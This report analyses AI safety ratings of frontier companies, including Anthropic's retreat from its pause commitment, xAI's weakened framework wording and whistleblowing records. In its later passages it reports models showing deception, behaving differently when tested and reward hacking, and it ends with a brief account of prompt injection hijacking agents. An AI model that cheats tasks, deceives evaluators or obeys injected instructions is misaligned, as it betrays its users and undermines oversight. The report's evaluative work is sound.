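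Anthropic made a large change in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The panel judged version 3.2, which keeps this approach.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's own commitments are less demanding. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons. For the risk that a model sabotages important work, it promises mainly to investigate and to publish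 more about how its systems behave and how it monitors them.

Anthropic can also now justify going ahead partly by citing marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what competitors' models already create. Alongside this, it can weigh the model's benefits and its own efforts to influence policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

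The case for this approach is that if several competitors already offer equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, a company that pauses gives up its position and barely reduces the danger. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that managers would break under pressure.

The panel objects that every company can reason this way. If four companies have equally dangerous models, each can point to the other three and conclude that its own adds little risk, so all four continue and the total risk remains. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers see this as a race to the bottom, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reasoning is also weak because the company making the comparison must judge its competitors' safeguards, often without seeing them.

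Conditional promises could still work if companies agreed on the conditions and could check each other's compliance. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both supported keeping open the option of a slowdown or halt, and the head of Google DeepMind has also expressed support for a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. None offered to act first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

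### Why Anthropic's framework grade rose

Anthropic's B- is the highest grade any company has received for its safety framework in the four editions. The panel gave that grade to the first version it had judged since Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause commitment. In the same edition, the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore that commitment.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute had separate indicators for "conditional pauses", whether companies adhere to their frameworks, and whether they keep their public commitments. It stopped listing these three separately in July 2025, when it adopted SaferAI's four broad indicators. Reviewers can still consider a pause commitment, but they must now divide their attention between it and everything else in the framework.

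Much of the rest of Anthropic's framework arguably improved. Reviewers judged it the most detailed and praised its definitions, risk tiers and account of how harm could occur. The Future of Life Institute also calls the roughly annual outside review of Anthropic's procedures a positive change.

Reviewers also had Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to consider. It counts more than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in financial damage, as examples of large-scale harm. These figures closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, but Anthropic explains that in its Responsible Scaling Policy "catastrophic risk" means something more extreme, such as a threat to humanity's existence. The figures therefore do not apply to that policy, from which Anthropic removed the pause commitment, even though they make the two documents look precise when read together.

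The rise may also be very small. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7 and a B- from 2.7 up to 3.0, so Anthropic may have gained from 0.01 to almost 0.7 points. The reviewer who condemned the retreat may have given Anthropic a low grade that the other reviewers' grades outweighed.

Under any of these explanations, the grade mostly reflects how fully a company describes its risk management, not how firmly it has committed to halting a dangerous model. A company can lengthen and clarify its framework while withdrawing the promise that would be hardest to keep, so anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic would halt such a model has to read the clause on pausing.

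## Who is named a laggard and who is never rated

Three companies failed the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index: xAI with a score of 0.65 out of 4.3, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33. In SaferAI's December 2025 study, Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) had the lowest scores. The two groups don't overlap, mainly because DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework for SaferAI to score, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Magic, Naver or Cohere. Of the six, only xAI appears in both ratings. SaferAI gave it 16%, tying it with Nvidia for eighth place out of twelve.

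### What the failing grades rest on

A company can fail because of something it did, or because outsiders found nothing to assess. In the Risk Assessment domain, for example, staff at the Future of Life Institute found nothing for DeepSeek or Mistral on any of the six indicators. Neither company had disclosed tests for dangerous capabilities, its method for drawing out a model's full abilities, an uplift trial, an independent review, outside testing or a programme that pays people to find flaws.

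Staff found material on three of the six for xAI. The company published tests of Grok 4.1 on biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, and ran the tests of dangerous knowledge on a version without safeguards. The results showed more deception and manipulation than before. xAI also pays outsiders who find ordinary security flaws, but it excludes problems with how its models behave. It published nothing on whether Grok could automate AI research. Reviewers gave xAI a D- for this weak evidence and an F to the other two companies, which published none.

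The next table separates the two kinds of evidence across all six domains.

| Company | What it did, or how its models behaved | What it did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok's sexualised images of real people; capability tests with large gaps; a framework with no oversight body | Survey answers; a whistleblowing policy; any outside testing before release |
| DeepSeek | Weak resistance to attacks; release of model weights with no protection against removing safeguards | Survey answers; a whistleblowing policy; a framework; any tests for dangerous capabilities |
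| Mistral | Worst average in all four benchmark collections; the same type of release as DeepSeek; leaders who play down severe risks | Survey answers; a whistleblowing policy; a framework; any tests for dangerous capabilities |

Mistral's missing framework is more than silence, because the company promised at Seoul to publish one. DeepSeek never made that promise.

DeepSeek's overall score is 0.47 and Google DeepMind's is 2.01, even though their models performed about equally well in the four benchmark collections. The two tied on one, DeepSeek did slightly better on another, and Google DeepMind did somewhat better on the remaining two. Most of the gap in overall scores must therefore come from what Google DeepMind publishes and DeepSeek doesn't, such as a framework, test reports and safety research.

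Mistral has a worse record on tests that outsiders ran. One of these, AIR-Bench, contains 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, based on government regulations and company policies. Mistral's model refused 40% of them. The next-lowest rate was 77%, for models from Google DeepMind and xAI.

Mistral also ranks last on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, but this result is less certain. The benchmark averages five tests, including a multiple-choice test of social bias that counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected text. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on this test and Google DeepMind's scored zero. Guessing among the three options would score about 0.33, so both models may have given answers in the wrong format.

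The evidence sheet also appears to treat the two companies differently. Google DeepMind's published average of 0.87 matches the average of its four tests other than the bias test, while Mistral's 0.67 includes the bias test. Without it, Mistral would average about 0.81 and Z.ai would come last with about 0.77. The AIR-Bench result is therefore better evidence than this average that Mistral's safeguards are weak.

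The low scores in SaferAI's study are based only on what companies wrote. Cohere, for example, excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI from its framework, arguing that the methods used to study how likely these dangers are have "limited" maturity. Stelling and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, but they accept that a careful company may write little down.

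Last place also depends on the subject. On safeguards alone, xAI scored 5%, below Magic and Naver (8% each) and Cohere (12%).

### How the low-ranked companies respond

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so its business customers can modify a model and add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP report published by eNCA, includes a similar complaint from Mistral that the Index doesn't suit its approach.

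The Index treats open weights as a risk because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. But its user privacy indicator favours Mistral, since customers who have the weights can run a model without sending their data to the developer.

Releasing model weights also doesn't explain most of Mistral's low grades. Z.ai also releases its frontier model's weights, and that model refused 94% of the AIR-Bench requests, more than any other company's. A company that releases weights can still publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey.

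Other low-ranked companies have said less. After the December 2025 ratings came out, The Independent asked Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai for comment. Its article, *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*, includes statements from OpenAI and Google but none from these four.

### Comparing companies under different laws

Chinese developers publish few voluntary commitments, but they work under binding national rules. The Future of Life Institute tells reviewers that these rules require companies to register their algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or remove it from app stores. Companies also tend to follow recommended standards, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its binding duties.

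A company in this position may have little reason to publish its own promises. It may also show officials test results that the public never sees. The institute admits it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises or to follow draft laws and standards.

Chinese law helps to explain some of the Chinese companies' better results. It requires them to label AI-generated text, so the institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with labelling it. Its staff found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral.

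The law helps much less in interpreting the companies' silence about the most severe risks. According to the institute, China has no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as possible dangers, but the testing it would require focuses on cyberattacks. So even if DeepSeek followed every Chinese rule, outsiders couldn't conclude that it had tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

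Reviewers gave Chinese companies some credit for their legal duties but wanted more from the companies themselves. The institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It also quoted the criticism that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance is "complete passivity".

This standard will be harder to apply fairly as American and European laws take effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks before any law required them, but California now requires large developers to have one. If reviewers discount safety practices that Chinese companies adopt to comply with the law, they should eventually do the same for American companies.

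A company's country doesn't reliably predict its rank. In December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had the lowest grades, but Z.ai, another Chinese company, finished ahead of Meta in the order given by Fortune (2025). The Independent's report that Chinese companies had the lowest grades was therefore only partly right. In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished above xAI and Mistral. The institute contrasts Mistral's last place with the European Union's lead in regulation, but a single company's rank can't show how well European developers manage risk.

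### Should silence count as failure?

The main argument for failing a silent company is that the public can't rely on precautions it can't see. Companies control what they disclose, so a rater that gave them the benefit of the doubt would reward those that hide bad results. Outsiders can also reasonably suspect that a silent company has less to report, because a company with strong safeguards that it could easily describe would have good reason to describe them.

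That inference is weaker when disclosure carries risks. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability. A developer may also worry about revealing its methods to competitors, or may answer mainly to a government that doesn't ask it to publish. In those cases, a careful company and a careless one could both stay silent.

The Index's F for Risk Assessment implies that a company has no credible assessment and that serious harm is uncontrolled. DeepSeek's silence supports the first claim, as far as outsiders can tell, but is poor evidence for the second. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret silence when they graded governance.

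Giving silence the same grade as bad practice can also weaken the reward for honesty. Z.ai admitted in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing, and it received the same F for risk assessment as DeepSeek, which didn't answer. Z.ai got a slightly better grade for information sharing, though, a D against DeepSeek's D-.

A low grade for a company that has not disclosed its practices is reasonable as a measure of how much assurance the company has given the public, but it misleads readers who take it as a finding that the company has no safeguards. The institute could reduce the confusion by printing beside each grade the number of indicators on which it found no evidence. For DeepSeek and Mistral, that number would be six out of six in Risk Assessment.

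### How raters choose companies

The Future of Life Institute looks for companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest heavily in new ones. For the Summer 2026 edition, it checked Arena's leaderboard of AI models on April 11. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and generally keeps companies from the previous edition that still meet its other criteria.

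DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute selected companies, but the institute kept the company for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date but in time for the institute to include it in the evidence.

Mistral is the only European company in the Index, so it alone meets the regional requirement. According to the Financial Times' *Europe’s AI champion Mistral vulnerable to Russian disinformation, study finds*, many in the industry think Mistral's open models lag behind those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Index nonetheless grades Mistral and not Moonshot. The institute doesn't list the companies it rejected, so readers can't tell how close Moonshot came to being included.

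SaferAI uses a simpler rule and scores only companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and then did so. A company that publishes a poor framework can therefore come last, while one that breaks its promise gets no score. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. If SaferAI gave each of them 0%, the score it uses when a company doesn't mention something, the median would fall from 18% to 13.5%, and Cohere would move from last of twelve to twelfth of eighteen.

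| Companies | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Graded | Scored |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Graded | No score: signed at Seoul but published no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Graded | No score: did not sign at Seoul and published no framework |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Not graded | Scored |
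| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Not graded | No score: signed at Seoul but published no framework |
| Moonshot, Xiaomi | Not graded | No score: did not sign at Seoul |

The most serious omissions are in the last row. Moonshot and Xiaomi build some of the strongest open-weight models, and neither rating covers them. Anyone who downloads such a model can keep using it even if the developer later discovers a danger and withdraws it.

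Tests of models provide some evidence about unrated developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tested models acting with little supervision. Open models from Moonshot, Nvidia and Z.ai were among the worst for reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. But models from Google DeepMind and xAI also did this often, so the results don't show that companies missing from the Index are always worse than those in it. The tests also provide little information about how Moonshot makes decisions or whether its staff can report concerns.

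A public leaderboard also omits models that people outside the company can't use, so a rater relying on it could miss a powerful model that a company trained and kept for its own research.

### If the least careful developer sets the risk

These omissions matter most for harms that a single developer can cause. If eight companies refuse to help someone make a biological weapon and a ninth agrees, the person can use the ninth, so the industry's average grade is a poor measure of how safe the public is from this type of harm.

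To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose eight careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one careless developer has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.8%. Halving the risk at all eight careful developers would reduce the total only to about 5.4%, while halving it at the careless one would reduce it to about 3.3%.

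A rating that leaves out developers can't identify the least careful one with confidence, because an unrated developer might score lower than any rated one. Moonshot and Xiaomi, for example, aren't in the Index, and either could score below Mistral's 0.33, the Index's lowest score. Each of the three newcomers so far came last, so the lowest score in an edition can depend on which companies the institute chose to include.

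This reasoning applies to some harms more than others. When chatbots encourage self-harm or leak private data, the total damage depends on every company's conduct and on how many people use each product. A popular company with average safeguards could do more damage than a careless one with few users.

### Careless companies with weak models

A careless developer may add little risk if its models are weak. A model that can't give useful help with a biological weapon is not dangerous in that respect, even if it answers every question about one. If Mistral's models are weak, its last place would matter less than its score suggests, and a small lapse at Anthropic or OpenAI could be worse than a large one at Mistral.

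A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous if it can do the harmful task. By 2025, several leading companies had models that they thought needed extra safeguards against biological misuse. A developer one year behind would reach the same level in 2026. If it then released the weights without protections, users could get abilities that the leaders had considered too risky to offer without safeguards.

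A freely downloadable model without safeguards adds less risk if an equally capable one is already available. It may still add some, for instance by being cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

To show how much risk a low-ranked company adds, a rating would have to measure capability and safeguards separately. Testers would remove the refusals from each company's best model and give every model the same dangerous tasks, to find out what it could do for a determined user. They would then test how hard the refusals are to bypass, including by retraining the model if its weights are public. For biological weapons, they would also need trials comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet and existing free models. A low-ranked company would add little risk if its model, without safeguards, gave novices no meaningful advantage.

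The Index can't do this yet because it gets most of its evidence on dangerous capabilities from the companies, and DeepSeek and Mistral supplied none. SaferAI doesn't consider how strong a company's models are. But because DeepSeek and Mistral release their weights, testers with enough money and expertise could run much of this assessment without the companies' permission. For a closed model such as xAI's Grok, they would need the company to provide a version without safeguards.

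## What public documents can show about practice

Raters rarely see how a company handles a model before release, so they infer how careful the company is from what it publishes. They work out what a text commits the company to do, then assume that the company does it and that doing it makes severe harm less likely. If any of these steps is wrong, the score can overstate or understate the company's care.

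### From text to lower risk

Some passages in safety frameworks look like commitments but don't bind the company to anything. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. It also "would temporarily fully shut down" a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In the final version that August, xAI (2025) changed "would" to "may" in both places and dropped "immediately". Both versions show that the company has thought about emergencies, but readers can't tell from the second what it would do in one.

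The value of a firm published commitment depends on whether the company keeps it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their own frameworks.

A company can also keep a promise exactly but reduce risk very little. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that sets its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or hires auditors with too little expertise or independence. Such a company would still score well on their criteria for thresholds and audits.

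xAI's final framework shows how this can happen. Its only deployment threshold for loss of control is that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objects in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". xAI itself acknowledges that realistic tests are hard to build, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

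The framework's other threshold, which is closer to the harm it concerns, allows a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But an average rate doesn't show how well the safeguards resist a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

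### Four kinds of company

Combining strong or weak documents with strong or weak practice gives four kinds of company.

| | Strong practice | Weak practice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong documents | The company promises a lot and does it. Its high score is fair. | The company promises a lot and does little. Its high score is too generous. |
| Weak documents | The company works carefully but describes little of it. Its low score is too harsh. | The company promises little and does little. Its low score is fair. |

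A rater who reads only documents can assess a company's published commitments but not its practice. The rater cannot tell a company that keeps its excellent promises from one that ignores them or, among companies that publish little, a careful one from a careless one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot distinguish between these cases without independent auditing.

Documents can still be useful evidence if careful developers tend to write better ones. Suppose half of developers are careful, and 80% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones publish strong documents. Finding a strong document then raises the chance that its developer is careful from 50% to 67%, and finding a weak one lowers it to 25%.

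The evidence gets weaker as more careless companies publish strong documents. If 70% of them did, finding such a document would raise the chance that a company is careful only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

### xAI and Grok 4

Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 as an example of how companies may not follow through on their commitments. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, they write, but Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model came out without a system card.

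The February draft of the framework was in force at the time, and its wording was looser than that. xAI wrote that it "may publish" several types of information, including benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences" when it released a major model. It also expected the draft to apply only to models "not currently in development", and outsiders don't know whether work on Grok 4 had already begun. On a literal reading, xAI may not have broken any firm promise in its framework, because none covered the case.

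xAI is on weaker ground with its other promises. It planned to publish an updated framework within three months and took about six. At Seoul it had also agreed to be publicly transparent about how it carried out its commitments, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary. Releasing a leading model with no account of its safety tests is hard to square with that pledge. Other companies have also reported late or not at all. Google took months to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model.

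xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, 2025, the same as the final framework. Readers therefore got the test results and the thresholds together, more than a month after the public got the model. They can't tell whether xAI chose the thresholds before or after it saw the results.

Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI removed specific capability thresholds between the draft and the final version. The table compares the two texts.

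| Test | Example threshold in the draft | Comparison score given in the draft | Final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 35.4% (best models, January 2025) | Test listed, no threshold |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | Test listed, no threshold |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 50% | 79% (human experts) | Test not listed |
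| BioLP-bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | Test listed, no threshold |
| Cybench (professional hacking exercises) | 30% | 35% (leading model, 2024) | Test listed, no threshold |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | Test listed, no threshold |
| MASK (dishonesty) | Under 50% | None | Under 50% |
| Four measures of a model's values, such as wanting power | One figure each | None | Tests not listed |
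| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | None | None | Under 5% answered |

The figures in xAI's draft were placeholders. For each misuse test, xAI printed "X%" followed by an example, and said it would set the real thresholds in a future version. The thresholds it later dropped were therefore proposals that had never been in force. The final version has only two thresholds, but xAI presents both as conditions for deployment, a firmer commitment than any in the draft's table.

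The abandoned thresholds would still have been demanding. Every score the draft gives for an existing model is already above the example threshold, so a capable new model could have stayed below it only if its safeguards made it refuse or fail the questions. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. This is unsurprising, since a model from 2024 had already exceeded one of them, but it suggests that adopting the thresholds would have required xAI to add protections or explain an exception. The draft allowed exceptions where the expected benefits of a release outweighed the risks.

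xAI's documentation has since become more regular. In a new framework dated December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's law, and xAI (2026) issued another version in June 2026 that draws on the EU's Code of Practice. The text therefore did change between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, so the fall in xAI's framework grade may not be a different verdict on the same document. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests on weapons, hacking and manipulation and cites the December framework as the reason for running them. Anyone can now check whether a card exists and covers the subjects the framework names. Checking whether xAI ran the tests well would take access to the model and the test records.

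### Studies of kept promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often companies keep their word. It covers eight promises on safety, security and public trust that companies made to the White House, mostly in 2023. The team divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, using evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

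The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

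Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above 67%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because with eleven zeros and a maximum of 67%, the average can't be above 21%.

These percentages measure how well the companies' public disclosures show that they kept their promises. The researchers used only information that the companies themselves had released, so a zero means that they found no adequate evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and a company that kept its promises without publishing evidence would score badly.

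A high score can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, largely because many of them had no models that produced either and so met the promise automatically. The eight that had such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Since nobody recorded what companies did before they signed, the study can't show that the promises changed their behaviour.

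A journalist at MIT Technology Review had asked the companies directly in 2024, and six of the seven original signatories replied, according to Wang and colleagues. The replies contained evidence of adversarial testing, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting. Self-reports and public records point to similar gaps, though the companies supply the evidence in both cases.

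Outsiders can check one of the Seoul commitments, the promise to publish a safety framework, without the companies' help. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the signatories' documents, listed eleven frameworks in early 2025, soon after the deadline, and only twelve by December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Only 60% of signatories kept a promise that is simple and easy to check, so there is little reason to assume that companies do better on practices that outsiders can't see.

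Companies do worse under stricter standards. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked the original 16 signatories against each part of the pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a copy of the nonprofit's press release, reports that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, failed at least one part. This measure groups Meta, which had published a framework, with Mistral, which had not.

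Even the number of published frameworks depends on what counts as a framework. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, written by the tracker's author, asks whether policies that let a company abandon its promises if competitors do worse "really count as fulfilling a commitment". A tracker will overstate follow-through if it accepts any document with the right title, and it will find almost no frameworks if it requires unconditional promises.

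Cumming (2025) announced the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The article measures companies against "emerging global standards", although its headline suggests that reviewers compared each company's conduct with its own promises. A company can miss those standards while keeping every promise it has made, so the index doesn't settle whether companies' practices match their commitments.

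### What raters say they cannot see

The security of model weights matters because a thief who copied them could remove the model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting weights, since they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the hacking risks their models create, which is a different subject. SaferAI does score security, but it bases the score on the text of a company's safety framework. In February 2025, xAI wrote that it intended to introduce "appropriate" security standards, and in August it wrote that it had done so, but readers can't confirm the change from either document.

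Safety culture is harder still to document. The term covers whether staff raise problems, whether managers listen, and whether a team under deadline pressure still runs the last test. A framework can name the person who approves a release without showing whether staff feel able to give that person bad news. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture.

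Raters also have to take much of the published evidence on trust. The institute calls its inability to verify companies' claims a significant limitation given the stakes. If a company exaggerated its test results, the Index's reviewers could grade it too generously. Stelling and colleagues write that judging the quality of a company's processes would require internal documents and data on whether its safeguards work as intended.

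In July 2026 the institute itself described stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its reason was that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. This is good evidence that executives' speeches are a poor guide to lobbying, but weaker evidence about whether these companies run the tests that their frameworks describe.

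### Whistleblowing policies and records

Whistleblowing is one of the few areas where the Index collects both a company's policy and a record of its conduct. Staff at the institute score each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as anonymous reporting, protection against retaliation and deadlines for a response. They take most of the items from international standards and give a zero where they find no information. The sheet also lists known disputes between each company and its employees.

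| Company | Policy score (out of 10) | Record listed in the July 2026 sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | No known retaliation; gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Complaints by three current or former Google employees, at least two of them contested |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature; earlier disputes over non-disparagement clauses |
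| Meta | 4.7 | Enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| xAI | 1.0 | Leak by employees uneasy about a project that recorded their faces |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Dismissal in 2021 of an employee who had reported a sexual assault |
| Mistral | 0.5 | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.0 | Nothing found |

Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. They considered Meta the starkest case. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left.

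The individual policy scores already pointed to this problem. Meta got 10 out of 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits, but zero on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements can't stop employees from raising safety concerns. Readers could have seen where Meta's protection was weakest by checking the individual items, so in this case the document was more informative than its average score of 4.7.

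Other entries are weaker evidence of a gap between policy and practice. An AI engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel; Google denies the claim. A tribunal dismissed all three of a sales employee's claims, including one that she was mistreated for whistleblowing. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination. Its best-known disputes over non-disparagement clauses date from 2024, before the January 2026 policy that the institute scored. Several cases, including those at Alibaba and in Google's sales team, have nothing to do with AI safety. They may show how a company treats people who complain, but it could treat an engineer who reports a dangerous model differently.

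In the table, the three companies with no disputes on record have almost no policy, while three of the four with the best policies have disputes on record. This is probably because large American companies attract more press coverage and lawsuits, and because employees with some protection are more willing to complain, rather than because good policies cause disputes.

Figures on how employees use whistleblowing policies would be better evidence of practice than either the policies or the scandals. A company could publish how many reports it received, how quickly it investigated them, how many people complained of retaliation afterwards and whether staff trust the system. These figures would still come from the company, but they would cover what happened as well as what it promised. According to the institute, many large companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, are highly transparent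 about their whistleblowing systems, and some publish annual statistics. All nine companies in the Index score zero for measuring whether their system works.

### The case for scoring documents

Outsiders can hold a company to what it publishes. Without both published versions of xAI's emergency plans, critics could not have shown that xAI had weakened them, and some laws now penalize companies for breaking their frameworks. Publication helps most when outsiders can see that a promise has been broken. In July 2025, they could see that Grok 4 had no system card, but not which tests xAI had run. Critics can do much less with a promise about internal conduct until an insider, an auditor or an accident reveals what happened.

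Vague wording is also informative. A company that writes "may" where a competitor writes "will" has chosen to leave itself more discretion, and a customer or regulator should know that. But the choice shows how far the company is willing to bind itself, not how it will behave. Lawyers may have insisted on the cautious wording while engineers follow a strict routine. Readers also disagree about what vague text requires. Wang and colleagues cite ambiguous promises as a core reason their two scorers initially differed on almost a quarter of the combinations.

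SaferAI's best reply, from Stelling and colleagues, is that they deliberately built the criteria around practices that companies should document publicly. They say the legal exposure this creates is part of the accountability a framework is supposed to provide. On this view, a low score is fair even to a company with excellent private practices, because the company hasn't given the public the assurance it owes them.

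That reply is persuasive for a question such as who can halt a release, since publishing the answer would not help an attacker. It is less persuasive for the security of model weights, where Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness could undermine protection. But for each of their security indicators, they found at least one company that satisfied it, so most companies could probably disclose more than they do without making theft easier. The reply still defends only low scores, because a company that wrote an exemplary framework and ignored it would meet SaferAI's criteria as well as one that followed it.

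## Checking the grades against model tests and incidents

Much evidence from model tests and incidents appeared after June 3, 2026, the cutoff for the latest AI Safety Index, and it allows a partial check on the grades.

### What the tests measure

The startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, on December 1, 2026. The tracker contains 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks concern agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision.

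The first measures reward hacking. Developers train agents by rewarding results, so an agent that finds the answer key can earn the same reward as one that does the work. Gray Swan gives each agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which it cheats. Learning to cheat may also lead to worse behavior. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report on the results, mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

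The second measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the agent follows the instructions, it works for the attacker instead of its user. The American standards agency NIST also calls this agent hijacking.

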